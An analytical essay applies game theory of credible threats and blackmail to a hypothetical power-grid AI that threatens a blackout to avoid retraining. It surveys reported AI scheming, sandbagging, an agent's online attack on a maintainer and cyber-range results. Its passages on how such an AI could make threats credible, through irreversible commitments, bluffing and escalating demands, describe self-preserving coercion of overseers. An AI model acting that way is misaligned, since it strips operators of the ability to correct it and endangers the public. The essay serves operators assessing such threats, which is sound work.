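# Judging whether an AI's threat to cause infrastructure failure is credible

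## What the threat is and what would make it credible

A threat is credible to the extent that its target believes the harm will follow if they refuse to comply. Economists and political scientists developed the theory of credible threats during the Cold War, chiefly to understand states with nuclear weapons. The theory is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help run power grids, payment systems or communications networks. Such a system might one day tell its operators that the service will fail if they shut the system down or retrain it, and the operators would have to decide whether to believe it.

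In a hypothetical case, an AI decides which power stations on a regional grid run each hour and when crews take lines and transformers out of service for repair. The grid's operator plans to retrain the AI, which will change how it behaves. The AI sends the control room a message saying that the region will lose power for a week if retraining starts. All numbers given for this grid are illustrative.

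The wording doesn't show whether the message is a threat or a warning. After some years in the job, the AI may have the only good information about which transformers are close to failing, so taking it out of service could lead to a long blackout even if it did nothing to cause one. In that case the message would be a warning, and the operator could check it like any other engineering forecast, by asking what exactly would fail and whether human schedulers could cope. If the message is a threat, the AI would cause the failure itself, and would hold off if the operator dropped the plan. An AI trying to apply pressure has an obvious reason to present a threat as a warning, so the operator can't tell which it is from the tone. Suppose, though, that further questions leave no doubt that the message is a threat.

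### Deterring and compelling

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrent threats, which are meant to stop someone from doing something, from compellent threats, which are meant to make someone do something they otherwise would not. The grid AI's threat at first appears to be deterrent, because the AI is running, retraining has not begun, and the AI asks only that the operator leave things as they are.

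But the meaning of "as they are" depends on the point in time used as the baseline. If the operator already retrains the system every six months, retraining is part of the status quo, and the AI is asking the operator to depart from it. The same is true if engineers have already started a first training run and would now have to stop it. In both cases the demand becomes compellent even though its wording is the same, and each side can see the other as changing the arrangement.

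Whether the AI is trying to deter or compel affects what the operator should expect next. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, the political scientist Slantchev (2014) attributes the difference largely to timing and initiative. Someone trying to deter an action can say what would trigger the threat, then wait indefinitely while the other side decides whether to act. Compelling an action requires a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall. So if the grid AI is in effect asking the operator to cancel something already under way, its threat is weak if it doesn't include a deadline.

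Salami tactics, which Slantchev discusses, can undermine a deterrent threat through a series of steps that are each too small to set off the punishment. The operator might retrain only the part of the system that plans maintenance, and some weeks later the part that forecasts demand. It is unclear at which step the AI's threat to cut power for a week would become believable.

### What the operator has to believe

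Giving in makes sense only if the operator believes three things: that the AI can cause the week-long blackout it threatens (capability), that it would still do so after the operator refused (resolve), and that it would hold back if the operator complied (assurance). Any threat implies this last promise, and without it the operator gains nothing by complying.

A threat's credibility is the probability that the AI can carry it out (its capability) multiplied by the probability that it would if it could (its resolve). If an operator thinks the AI has a one-in-two chance of having the means, and a one-in-five chance of using them if it does, it should put the chance of a deliberate blackout at one in ten. Whether that is high enough to justify giving way depends on the critical risk, the probability of punishment above which refusing is worse than yielding. Because the two probabilities multiply,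 strong evidence against either capability or resolve is enough to judge the threat a bluff, meaning one the AI cannot or would not carry out. If engineers could show that no instruction from the scheduler, including a bad maintenance plan, can black out the region for more than an hour, the threat of a week-long blackout would not be credible, whatever the AI's resolve.

Resolve is a fact about what the system would do in a particular situation, so the AI can have it without having feelings about retraining. The operator can misjudge it, just as an engineer can misjudge how a bridge will behave in a gale.

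### Why a threat may lapse once it has failed

Someone who makes a threat hopes not to have to carry it out. Slantchev points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. By the time punishment is due, the threat has already failed to change the target's mind, and carrying it out may hurt the threatener and gain them nothing.

A two-step game shows the difficulty. First the operator refuses or complies. If it refuses, the AI either causes the blackout or does nothing. The numbers below rank the outcomes for each side. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for the operator and, for the AI, outcomes that its behaviour favours more strongly.

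| Outcome | Operator | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operator complies and cancels retraining | −5 | 10 |
| Operator refuses, AI does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Operator refuses, AI causes the blackout | −100 | −5 |

The AI does worst in the last row because retraining goes ahead anyway, and because an operator that has just lost its grid for a week would probably delete the system instead of correcting it. Once the operator has refused, the AI gets −5 if it carries out the threat and 0 if it does nothing, so it does nothing. The operator can foresee this. It expects 0 from refusing and −5 from complying, so it refuses despite the threat.

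In a second pair of plans that looks stable, the operator complies, and the AI would black out the region if the operator refused. Neither side gains by changing its own plan while the other's stays fixed. Game theorists still reject this solution because it depends on a threat that the AI would not carry out if the operator refused.

Once the operator has refused, the AI's choice in the table depends only on its own payoffs, which are −5 for causing the blackout and 0 for not causing it. Raising the value it places on avoiding retraining from 10 to 1,000 doesn't change this choice, because that payoff is no longer available after a refusal. The operator's loss from the blackout is twenty times the AI's, but that doesn't affect the choice either. Slantchev sets out to disprove the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener, and the table supports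 him.

The United States had this problem in the Cold War, when many Europeans and Americans doubted that it would risk nuclear war over Western Europe once a Soviet invasion had begun. Slantchev argues that American troops stationed there eased the doubt because an invader would have had to destroy them, and Washington could hardly have accepted tens of thousands of deaths without fighting back.

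For the grid AI, the threat becomes credible if something raises that last −5 above zero. For example, the blackout might stop the retraining if the training computers draw on the same grid and have no other supply. The threat could also be credible if the AI doesn't reason backwards from payoffs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed an explanation of simulated blackmail that suggests this possibility. Infobae's *¿Se le puede enseñar a una IA a portarse bien?* (2026) summarises it: a model in a situation that its safety training didn't cover falls back on what it has read, including stories in which a cornered machine deceives people to avoid being switched off. An AI continuing such a story could carry out its threat even when an AI that weighed the payoffs would not. This is a hypothesis about today's language models, but it gives an operator reason not to be reassured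 by the table alone.

The AI could also give up its option of backing down. Slantchev illustrates the possible benefit with a game in which two sides decide at the same moment whether to escalate. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes. In the solution he considers the reasonable prediction, each side escalates one time in five and loses 0.2 on average. But if one side first destroys its own option of backing down, and the other side sees this, the other side gives way and the first gains 1.

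On a power grid, an automatic commitment to punish would be code that trips breakers across the region as soon as a retraining job starts, and that the AI cannot cancel. Slantchev requires such a commitment to be both observable and irreversible. An operator that owns the machines has a fair chance of finding and deleting the code, which would make the commitment reversible. Automatic punishment is also dangerous for everyone, because a trigger sensitive enough to detect real retraining may fire on a routine restart.

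### How an AI differs from a state

Governments usually know roughly what weapons they have, and their rivals can count many of them. But an AI's developer learns what the system can do by testing it, and tests can miss things. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists several weaknesses of current tests, including that a model may work out that it is being tested and then hide or underplay its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A clean test report therefore does not prove that the grid AI lacks the means to carry out its threat. The AI's claim to have the means also proves little, since it may never have tried.

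Unlike a state, an AI may also run as copies in many places, so switching off the one in the control room ends the threat only if no other copy has access to the grid. Experts disagree about how far a system could spread beyond its owner's machines. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, describes an AI renting computing power elsewhere so that nobody can unplug it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, replies that the most capable current models need massive data centres to run, and that few places could host them.

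Cutting the power is also harder than it sounds. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials would have no quick, lawful way to do it to a system that had escaped its deployer's control. The obstacles it lists include the difficulty of locating the system and on-site backup power, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. The operator in the invented case is better placed than those officials, provided the AI runs only on the operator's own machines.

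States carry out threats that also harm themselves partly so that they will be believed the next time. An AI has little or no record of carrying out or abandoning threats, and it may have no next time, since retraining could remove the disposition that a reputation for firmness would serve. Scott Shambaugh, a software volunteer whom an AI agent attacked online in February 2026, argues in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that reputation keeps people honest but does not restrain an agent that is "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated". This is partly reassuring for the grid operator, because an AI with no future reputation to protect has one less reason to carry out its threat. But the operator also lacks the record it would ordinarily use to judge the AI's resolve.

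The largest difference favours the operator. No government can read a rival's deliberations and rewrite its preferences, but an AI's operator can log everything the system does, run a copy of it in a simulated crisis, and train it to behave differently. Infobae reports that when Anthropic showed a model the right answers to 10,000 examples resembling its tests, failures fell only from 22% to 15%. They fell to 3% when the answers were rewritten so that the model explained why deception was wrong and why a person should decide. The model also did worse on unfamiliar problems after practising on near-copies of the test. An operator can therefore change an AI's resolve but can't be sure how widely the change will apply. The AI in the grid case is objecting to this power to retrain it, so if it is going to act at all, it has a reason to act before the retraining.

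### Whether any AI has made such a threat

As of late November 2026, there were no reports of an AI outside a test threatening to bring down infrastructure. But in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" (Fortune, 2026). Few people worried, because the chatbot had no way to carry out these threats.

The attack on Shambaugh comes closer. He maintains Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and he rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent searched his public record and published an article under its own account that accused him of hypocrisy and insecurity. Its owner later admitted to having left it almost unsupervised but denied ordering the attack, according to Infobae. In the two-step game, this agent went straight from refusal to punishment without first making a threat. But publishing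 a blog post took it very little effort, and a system would have to do far more to black out a region.

In other incidents in 2026, AI systems acted without authorisation but made no conditional demands. OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes models inventing identities to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

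The absence of a known case is only moderate evidence that none has occurred. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts and found 698 incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of goals at odds with those of developers or users, between October 2025 and March 2026. None was catastrophic. But the transcripts were of exchanges people had chosen to post on the social network X, where a message to a utility's control room would be unlikely to appear. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, similarly cautions that companies may have had much more severe incidents than the 44 in its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, but did not report or did not catch them.

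## How probable the failure must be before giving way makes sense

With so little record to go on, the grid operator can't be sure whether the AI would black out the region. But the operator can still work out its critical risk and ask whether the real chance of a blackout is higher or lower.

### Ellsberg's critical risk

The method comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture he gave in March 1959, treats blackmail as a game with the same structure as the two-step game between the operator and the AI.

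One of Ellsberg's cases was a bank robbery in New York in December 1958. A woman handed a teller a note in which she claimed to have a glass of acid and two accomplices, and told him to fill a bag with banknotes. The teller saw about ninety customers and a water glass of colourless liquid, and he handed over $3,420. The mathematician Bill Casselman adds, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, that the woman dropped the bag on the pavement outside and ran away when somebody tried to give it back.

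The teller couldn't test the liquid, but he could compare costs. Casselman puts the damage at 0 if the teller refuses and nothing happens, 20 if he pays, and 100 if he refuses and the woman carries out her threat. If *p* is the probability that she carries it out, refusing costs 100*p* on average, which equals 20 when *p* is one in five. Above that probability, the critical risk, the teller should pay. Below it he should refuse. The general formula is:

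critical risk = (cost of giving way − cost of an unpunished refusal) ÷ (cost of a punished refusal − cost of an unpunished refusal)

In the grid example, suppose the operator loses 0 if it refuses and the AI doesn't carry out its threat, 10 if it cancels the retraining, and 100 if the week-long blackout happens. The loss from cancelling was only 5 in the earlier game, but it now includes the harm of running an AI that the operator can no longer correct. The critical risk is 10 out of 100, or 10%. This equals the one-in-ten chance of a deliberate blackout in the earlier example, so refusing and cancelling have the same expected loss.

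These numbers look more precise than anyone could make them, but the operator doesn't need to put a price on a week without power. Casselman explains that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern measured preferences by means of gambles. On their approach, rating the harm of cancelling at 10 and of a blackout at 100 just means that the operator finds a certain cancellation exactly as bad as a 10% chance of a blackout. So the managers can find their critical risk by asking themselves what is the highest chance of a week-long blackout they would accept in order to go ahead with the retraining. Sums of money would be a poor substitute, because the same loss hurts a company near bankruptcy more than a rich one.

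A larger threatened harm lowers the threshold. If the harm from the blackout were 1,000 instead of 100, the critical risk would fall to 1%, so the AI has a reason to exaggerate. The operator can guard against this by asking whether the larger claim is also less believable. Exaggerating gains the AI nothing if a blackout ten times as harmful is also ten times less likely to be within its power.

The AI can also lower the risk at which giving way makes sense by asking for less. *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970), a draft written eleven years after the lecture, describes the coercer's problem as getting the risk that the target perceives above the target's critical risk, by changing one or both. If the grid AI wanted only a month's delay, and the operator would lose 1 from the delay, a perceived risk of just over 1% would be enough.

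Ellsberg was trying to explain why American pressure worked on the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 but later failed against North Vietnam. The Soviet leaders could take their missiles home without endangering their regime. He thought North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher, and its leaders had less reason to believe the threats. He says flatly that many American officials were wrong to think the stakes were similar in the two cases.

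Ellsberg worked on both the Cuban and Vietnam crises, and came away doubting that analytical models of coercion were much use for understanding real crises, let alone for telling leaders what to do. A large part of the problem was estimating the odds. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, called the approach that succeeded in Cuba a hundred-to-one shot. Ellsberg suspects that its success encouraged officials to try gradual pressure on North Vietnam, where he thinks the odds really were that long.

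That warning about false precision is fair, but the operator only needs to know whether the chance of a blackout is above or below the 10% threshold. If its engineers disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 4%, they don't need to settle it, because both figures are well under 10%. If their estimates run from 5% to 30%, they need more evidence.

### What the AI's promise is worth

The calculation so far holds only if cancelling the retraining removes the danger. If the AI still has a 5% chance of blacking out the region after the operator complies, the expected loss from giving way is 10 for the cancellation plus 5 for the remaining risk, and the critical risk rises to 15%. Ordinary storms and equipment faults don't affect the comparison, because they are equally likely whatever the operator decides.

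Only a serious AI could account for that 5%, since a bluffer can't or wouldn't cause a blackout. If the operator thinks there is a 15% chance that its AI is serious, a 5% chance of a blackout after compliance means that a serious AI would break its word one time in three. More generally, the critical risk is 10% divided by the probability that a serious AI keeps its word. If that probability is one half, the critical risk is 20%. If it is below one in ten, the operator should refuse even when it is certain that the AI is serious, because giving way would reduce the risk of a blackout too little to justify doing so.

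The operator has reason to doubt the AI's promise. Complying would leave the AI with a form of pressure that had just worked, and no court could enforce the promise if the AI used it again.

The AI might well use the threat again. After getting the retraining cancelled, it could demand that the operator keep fewer logs of its activity, and later that the operator stop looking for a replacement system. If giving way now means granting three demands, each with a loss of 10, the total loss is 30 and the critical risk is 30%. The operator should calculate this total before granting the first demand. If it grants two and refuses the third, it has lost 20 and still faces the same threat.

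An exception is an operator that can use the time it gains by complying. If three months of compliance allow it to train human schedulers and fit breakers that the AI can't control, it will have much less to fear from a second demand. It can then judge the first concession by whether the delay is worth what it gives up.

The further demands may also arise elsewhere. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the structure of such threats, points out that a one-off game between two players leaves out what each choice signals to others. If the same model schedules power for neighbouring regions, or if the next version learns from news reports what worked on the last operator, giving way has a downside that doesn't show up in this operator's accounts. A regulator would have reason to count it even if the operator did not.

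### How much bluffing to expect

The operator still needs an estimate to compare with its threshold, and that estimate depends on how many AIs would send the same message without meaning it. Suppose that of 1,000 AIs in the grid AI's position, 20, or 2%, are serious. The 2% is a placeholder for whatever figure the evidence on ability and willingness supports. Serious AIs always threaten, and always carry out the threat if the operator refuses. The other 980 can bluff or stay silent.

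If all 980 AIs that aren't serious stay silent, every threat is real and the operator should give way. If they all bluff, only 20 of the 1,000 threats are real. That is 2%, well below the critical risk of 10%, so the operator should refuse. If 180 of them (about 18%) bluff, 20 of the 200 threats are real, which is exactly the critical risk, so the operator is indifferent between giving way and refusing.

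Whether an AI gains by bluffing depends on how often the operator gives way. Suppose a bluffer gains 10 if the operator gives way and loses 40 if the operator refuses, perhaps because the operator deletes a system for threatening it when it would otherwise only have retrained the system. Bluffing breaks even when the operator gives way 80% of the time, since 80% of 10 and 20% of 40 are both 8. Any AI with these payoffs should therefore bluff if the operator gives way more often than that, but would lose on average if the operator gives way less often.

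When 18% of the others bluff and the operator refuses one threat in five, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. But this balance isn't a good result for the operator compared with other policies.

| Operator's policy | AIs that threaten | Average cost to the operator per AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | All of them | 10 |
| Always refuses | The serious 2% | 2 |
| Refuses 20% of threats | The serious 2% and about 18% of the rest | 2 |
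| Binds itself to refuse slightly more than 20% | The serious 2% | About 0.6 |

The last policy leads to much the smallest losses because it deters bluffers while still giving way to most of the serious AIs. It is also very hard to keep to, because once the bluffers stop making threats, the operator knows that each threat it receives is real, and it would rather lose 10 than 100. To keep deterring bluffers, it would have to refuse about one real threat in five and accept a week without power each time. The AI in the two-step game has the same difficulty.

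If bluffers lose nothing when the operator refuses, all 1,000 AIs threaten. The operator's estimate that 2% are serious is the same before and after receiving the message, so the message carries no information and the operator should ignore it. Penalties for failed threats can make the message informative by deterring some bluffers. On a real grid, however, threats and warnings can look alike, and if an operator deletes AIs for false threats, its AIs may not report a failing transformer unless they are certain of it.

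The balance of 18% and 80% also assumes that AIs adjust how often they bluff according to how well bluffing works. Repeated training on the results of past threats could cause this, but there are no past threats of this kind, so the first operator to receive one can't assume that the adjustment has happened. It can instead try several guesses about how often AIs bluff. If 2% of AIs are serious and half of the rest would bluff, the chance that a given threat is real is about 4%. If only one in twenty of the rest would bluff, the chance is about 29%. With a critical risk of 10%, the operator should refuse in the first case and give way in the second.

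### The Armada Collective emails

Something close to the game with free bluffing took place in 2016. Starting that March, businesses received emails signed "Armada Collective" that threatened to knock their networks offline with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a network with traffic from many machines at once. Cloudflare, which protects websites from such attacks, heard from more than 100 current and prospective customers who had received the emails. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, reports in *Empty DDoS Threats* (2016) that the demands ranged from 10 to 50 bitcoin, then about $4,600 to $23,000, and bore no relation to the target's size or wealth.

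Cloudflare found no attacks by the group, although nearly all the targets it knew of had refused to pay. Other companies in the same business told Cloudflare that they had seen none either. Some victims still paid, and an analyst at Chainalysis, which traces bitcoin payments, found that the group's addresses had received more than $100,000. Prince also gives the total as "hundreds of thousands of dollars" without explaining the difference, so the lower figure is safer. If the victims paid what the emails asked, $100,000 represents between four and 22 payments.

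The senders couldn't have kept their side of the bargain, because they had no way of knowing who had paid. They had asked several victims to send the same amount to the same bitcoin address during the same period, and the payments were anonymous. Paying therefore couldn't lower anyone's chance of an attack, and complying with a threat isn't justified, however probable the harm, if it makes no difference to that harm. The grid AI wouldn't have this weakness, because it could check whether the retraining job had started.

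People paid because the emails used the name of an earlier group that had carried out its threats before going silent in November 2015. The emails even invited recipients to look the name up. The earlier group had exaggerated too. It claimed that it could send 500 gigabits of traffic per second, and its imitators claimed twice that, but Cloudflare and similar companies never saw more than 60 from the earlier group.

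A company with only one of the emails could not have detected the shared address or the absence of attacks, which Cloudflare found by comparing more than 100 reports. Cloudflare sells protection and has a commercial interest in persuading people not to pay extortionists, but Prince also says that several other groups were carrying out their threats at the time, which does not serve that interest. Power grid operators would likewise benefit from sharing such messages with one another. If ten utilities run the same model and receive the same threat, they will learn more from what happens after the first refusal than from the threat's wording.

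### Why the two sides may miss a deal

A blackout after a refusal is bad for both sides, since the operator loses 100 when it could have lost 10 by giving way, and the AI is retrained or deleted anyway. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares extortion to a trade, because a payment that averts the punishment leaves both parties better off than in the worst case. If such a deal exists, two sides that understand their own interests ought to find it.

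Political scientists have the same puzzle about war, and the standard treatment is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state (half of 100, minus 20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war costs the two states *c*A and *c*B as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B, and such settlements exist as long as war costs something.

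No deal is possible if the two sides disagree enough about who would win. If each state is sure of victory, each thinks war is worth $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. Fearon doesn't think this explains war by itself. Two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one knows something the other doesn't, and they could avoid a costly war by telling each other. His explanation is that they have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, since a state that looks stronger or more determined gets better terms.

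He shows that a state learns nothing from a rival's declaration that it is ready to fight if the rival gives up nothing by making it. If the declaration led the state to demand less, every rival would make it, including those with no intention of fighting. The state would therefore make the same demand whatever the rival said, and the risk of war would be the same as if neither had spoken.

Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but it would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing. The statement had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had written on 18 July that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

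States may also hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Much of this gap came from Japan's knowledge of its own reformed army and of Russian weaknesses. Japan would have preferred a compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe a mere claim about the quality of Japanese troops.

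The grid AI could be in Russia's position in 1914. Suppose it is one of the 20 serious AIs, and all the others send the same message. The operator puts the chance of a blackout at 2%, refuses, and loses its grid for a week. Both sides would have preferred cancellation to this outcome, but a bluffer could have copied anything the AI said. The operator could have learned that the AI was serious only from an action that a bluffer would lose too much by taking.

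The operator might have granted a smaller demand. At 2%, the expected loss from the threat is 2, so the operator should agree to a month's delay that loses it 1, even though 98% of the AIs asking for it are bluffing. This makes small demands more dangerous than they look, because an operator that judges each one separately will grant three of them and lose 3, which is more than the expected loss from the threat.

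Fearon's theory explains how a deal can fail but doesn't predict when it will. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke replies that the conditions Fearon identifies are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute becomes a war is largely random. This is less of a problem for the operator than for a historian, because the operator has to compare a probability with a threshold and can do that without knowing what will happen.

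### Applying the bargaining model to AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflicts between people and AI systems. He thinks such conflicts are unusually likely to turn violent, partly because each side would struggle to estimate the other's strength. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test of its abilities doesn't show how likely it is to win a fight. Nobody can infer an AI's plans from its internal workings with much confidence, and AIs often behave unpredictably in situations unlike those developers tested them in. There has also never been a war of this kind to learn from.

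Goldstein recognises that difficulty alone wouldn't prevent a deal, because both sides might be uncertain in the same way. But he gives reasons to expect them to disagree. An AI may weigh evidence by methods quite unlike human ones. People may be overconfident, especially those who think of AIs as tools that could never oppose them. He also suggests that bluffing may have a larger effect than it does between states, because so little is known about what AIs can do.

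His other main worry is that neither side could trust the other to keep to a deal. Some bargains change the balance of power between the parties, and he gives the example of an AI that weakens itself by agreeing to have an off-switch. Retraining does the same. If the grid AI accepts it, the operator can remove the disposition to resist, and the AI can't enforce any concession it received in return. If the operator cancels it, the AI keeps its means of pressure and perhaps improves them. So a compromise such as retraining only the part of the system that forecasts demand would be fragile, since each side would judge it mainly by how it affected their position in the next negotiation.

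Goldstein limits the argument to AIs of roughly human-level power that reason strategically and have goals in conflict with human ones. He accepts that a system far stronger than humanity would have no more need to bargain than a person who steps on an ant-hill. The grid AI is far weaker than that and may not reach even the lower end of his range, since it could be weak in every respect except its control over a few hundred power stations and lines. His point about measurement applies to such a system better than his point about growing power, because the operator can limit what the scheduler controls.

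A more basic objection appeared in a comment on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, the LessWrong post that introduced the paper. The commenter had always pictured an AI disaster as something like a hurricane or an asteroid, and nobody can negotiate with a hurricane. An AI that states a demand appears to be negotiating, but its behaviour may not depend on the answer. A language model that has drifted into a story about a cornered machine might attack after the operator complies, or do nothing after the operator refuses. The operator's calculation covers this case and favours refusing, because complying doesn't help if the chance of a blackout is the same either way.

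How much the AI can keep private also matters. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* assumes that agents have no private information and that their commitments are fully credible. The paper makes these assumptions only to keep the analysis simple, and its author expects both to fail in practice. It therefore doesn't support the argument that Fearon's problem will fade as operators get better at inspecting their AIs.

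A bluffer in these models knows that it is bluffing, but the grid AI may not, a difference that neither Fearon nor Goldstein dwells on. If the AI has never tried to black out the region, it may have no better idea than the operator whether the protective relays would stop it. In that case, the operator's engineers will learn more about its capability by studying the relays than by asking the AI better questions.

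## What the record says about an AI's ability and willingness

The 2% in the bluffing example is the product of two estimates. The operator sees a 20% chance that its AI could cause a week-long blackout, and a 10% chance that an AI able to cause one would do so after a refusal. Out of 1,000 such AIs, 200 would be able to cause the blackout, and 20 of those would do it. The figures are illustrative, but a real operator could make its own estimates by starting from what has happened elsewhere and adjusting for how its system differs.

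The operator should make its starting estimate as if the AI had sent no message. If it raises the estimate because of what the message claims, and again because it received a threat, it counts the same message twice. The estimate can include evidence that the AI didn't produce, such as a list of the equipment that accepts the AI's instructions, or the way other models have behaved in tests.

### What failures and attacks have done

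Some accidents have caused much longer disruptions than the best-known attacks on power systems. In the table below, the figures for 2003 come from the joint American and Canadian inquiry, and the customer count for 2015 comes from American government investigators. The figures for 2016 come from Ukraine's grid company, and those for 2024 from Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. The Polish entry comes from the *Energy Sector Incident Report* and the *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), both by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team.

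| Event | Cause | Extent | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern US and Ontario, August 2003 | Lines touching trees, with failed alarm software | About 50 million people | Up to four days in parts of the US |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Attack | About 225,000 electricity customers | One to six hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Attack | About a fifth of the city's demand at that hour | Just over an hour |
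| Worldwide, July 2024 | Faulty CrowdStrike update | About 8.5 million Windows computers | 97% running again after six days |
| Poland, December 2025 | Attack | At least 30 wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants, but no loss of heat to customers | A short outage at one plant |

In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews restored power within hours by going to the substations and closing breakers by hand. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both Ukrainian attacks. Even state-backed attackers did not cut power to homes for a full day.

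The Polish case shows how much access an attacker can have without causing a blackout. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers destroyed equipment that grid companies use to monitor and control the sites remotely, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska thinks the attackers could have interrupted generation too, but says the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped at once. Intruders also spent months inside the network of a large plant that heats almost half a million customers' homes, but security software blocked them when they tried to wipe its computers.

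At a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents, the attackers did stop a steam turbine. Staff responded quickly enough that nobody lost heating, but CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had stopped the turbine. According to The Hacker News (2026), CERT Polska linked the attackers to a unit of Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence. If the region lost power after the grid operator refused its AI's demand, the operator might be just as unsure at first whether the AI was to blame.

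Based on the attacks alone, the operator might give an outsider a 3% chance of blacking out its region for a week. But the grid AI is an insider, which makes it more like CrowdStrike. Computers around the world accepted the company's update because they were set up to trust it. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed computers one by one. Airlines grounded flights, and Gulf News mentions disruption to hospitals, banks and government offices.

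Before the 2003 blackout, the alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working, so its control room didn't realise that it was losing lines until it was too late to contain the problem. A scheduler that took the wrong lines out of service could put a region in a similar position without breaking into anything. But most people had their power back within two days in 2003, and a week-long blackout would probably require damage to equipment that is hard to replace.

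### What the AI can already reach

Because the AI is already inside the grid's systems, the operator has to ask what its position allows it to do. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) suggest looking at the system's deployment context (its task and surroundings), its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (how far it may use those affordances). They focus on these because researchers still understand too little about how a model's own capabilities and tendencies lead to a loss of control.

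For the grid AI, the context is critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others. Its affordances are starting and stopping power stations and taking lines and transformers out of service. The estimate depends mostly on its permissions. If an engineer who understands the network has to approve every maintenance order, the AI would need to get a dangerous plan past that engineer. If stations follow its instructions automatically, it could cause trouble within the hour, though it would still have to get past the protective relays and the control room.

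Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more access. The operator should therefore check what the AI can control today, because the permissions in the original contract may be years out of date. If the operator finds that power stations follow the AI's instructions automatically but that people approve the maintenance plans, it might raise its estimate of the chance that the AI can cause the blackout from 3% to 15%.

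### Tests on simulated networks

An AI could also get past the limits on its access by breaking into other systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In results from spring 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges. The model completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company, in six of ten attempts.

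The other range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to a power grid. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. An earlier version of the model, with the same name, had never completed it, although AISI cautioned at the time that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. An operator that tested its AI's abilities last year and has since accepted the supplier's updates may be relying on a test of what is, in practice, a different system.

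These were easy targets. The networks were small and undefended, no one was trying to stop the attack, and the model started with access. AISI also notes that a model was not penalised for setting off alerts. A utility's network would have at least some defences, and its staff could disconnect equipment and run it by hand, as the Ukrainian crews did.

AISI has since built a harder range, "Zero Energy", and published the results on 1 December 2026. Despite its name, the range simulates a fictional company's office and research network and contains no power equipment. It has endpoint protection, encrypted or signed internal traffic and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that whenever OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra completed a run, it had taken over the network. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never managed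 to. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing.

Three things made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and an error in AISI's setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

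These results give the grid operator less reason to rely on the separation between the scheduler and the rest of its network. It should assume that a recent general-purpose model could find a way across if nobody were watching. But the tests end when the model controls some computers, so they don't show whether it could then damage enough equipment, or obstruct enough repairs, to leave a region without power for a week. The operator might therefore raise its estimate only from 15% to 20%. If its scheduler is a narrow optimisation program that can't write code or use other software, the results are no reason to raise the estimate.

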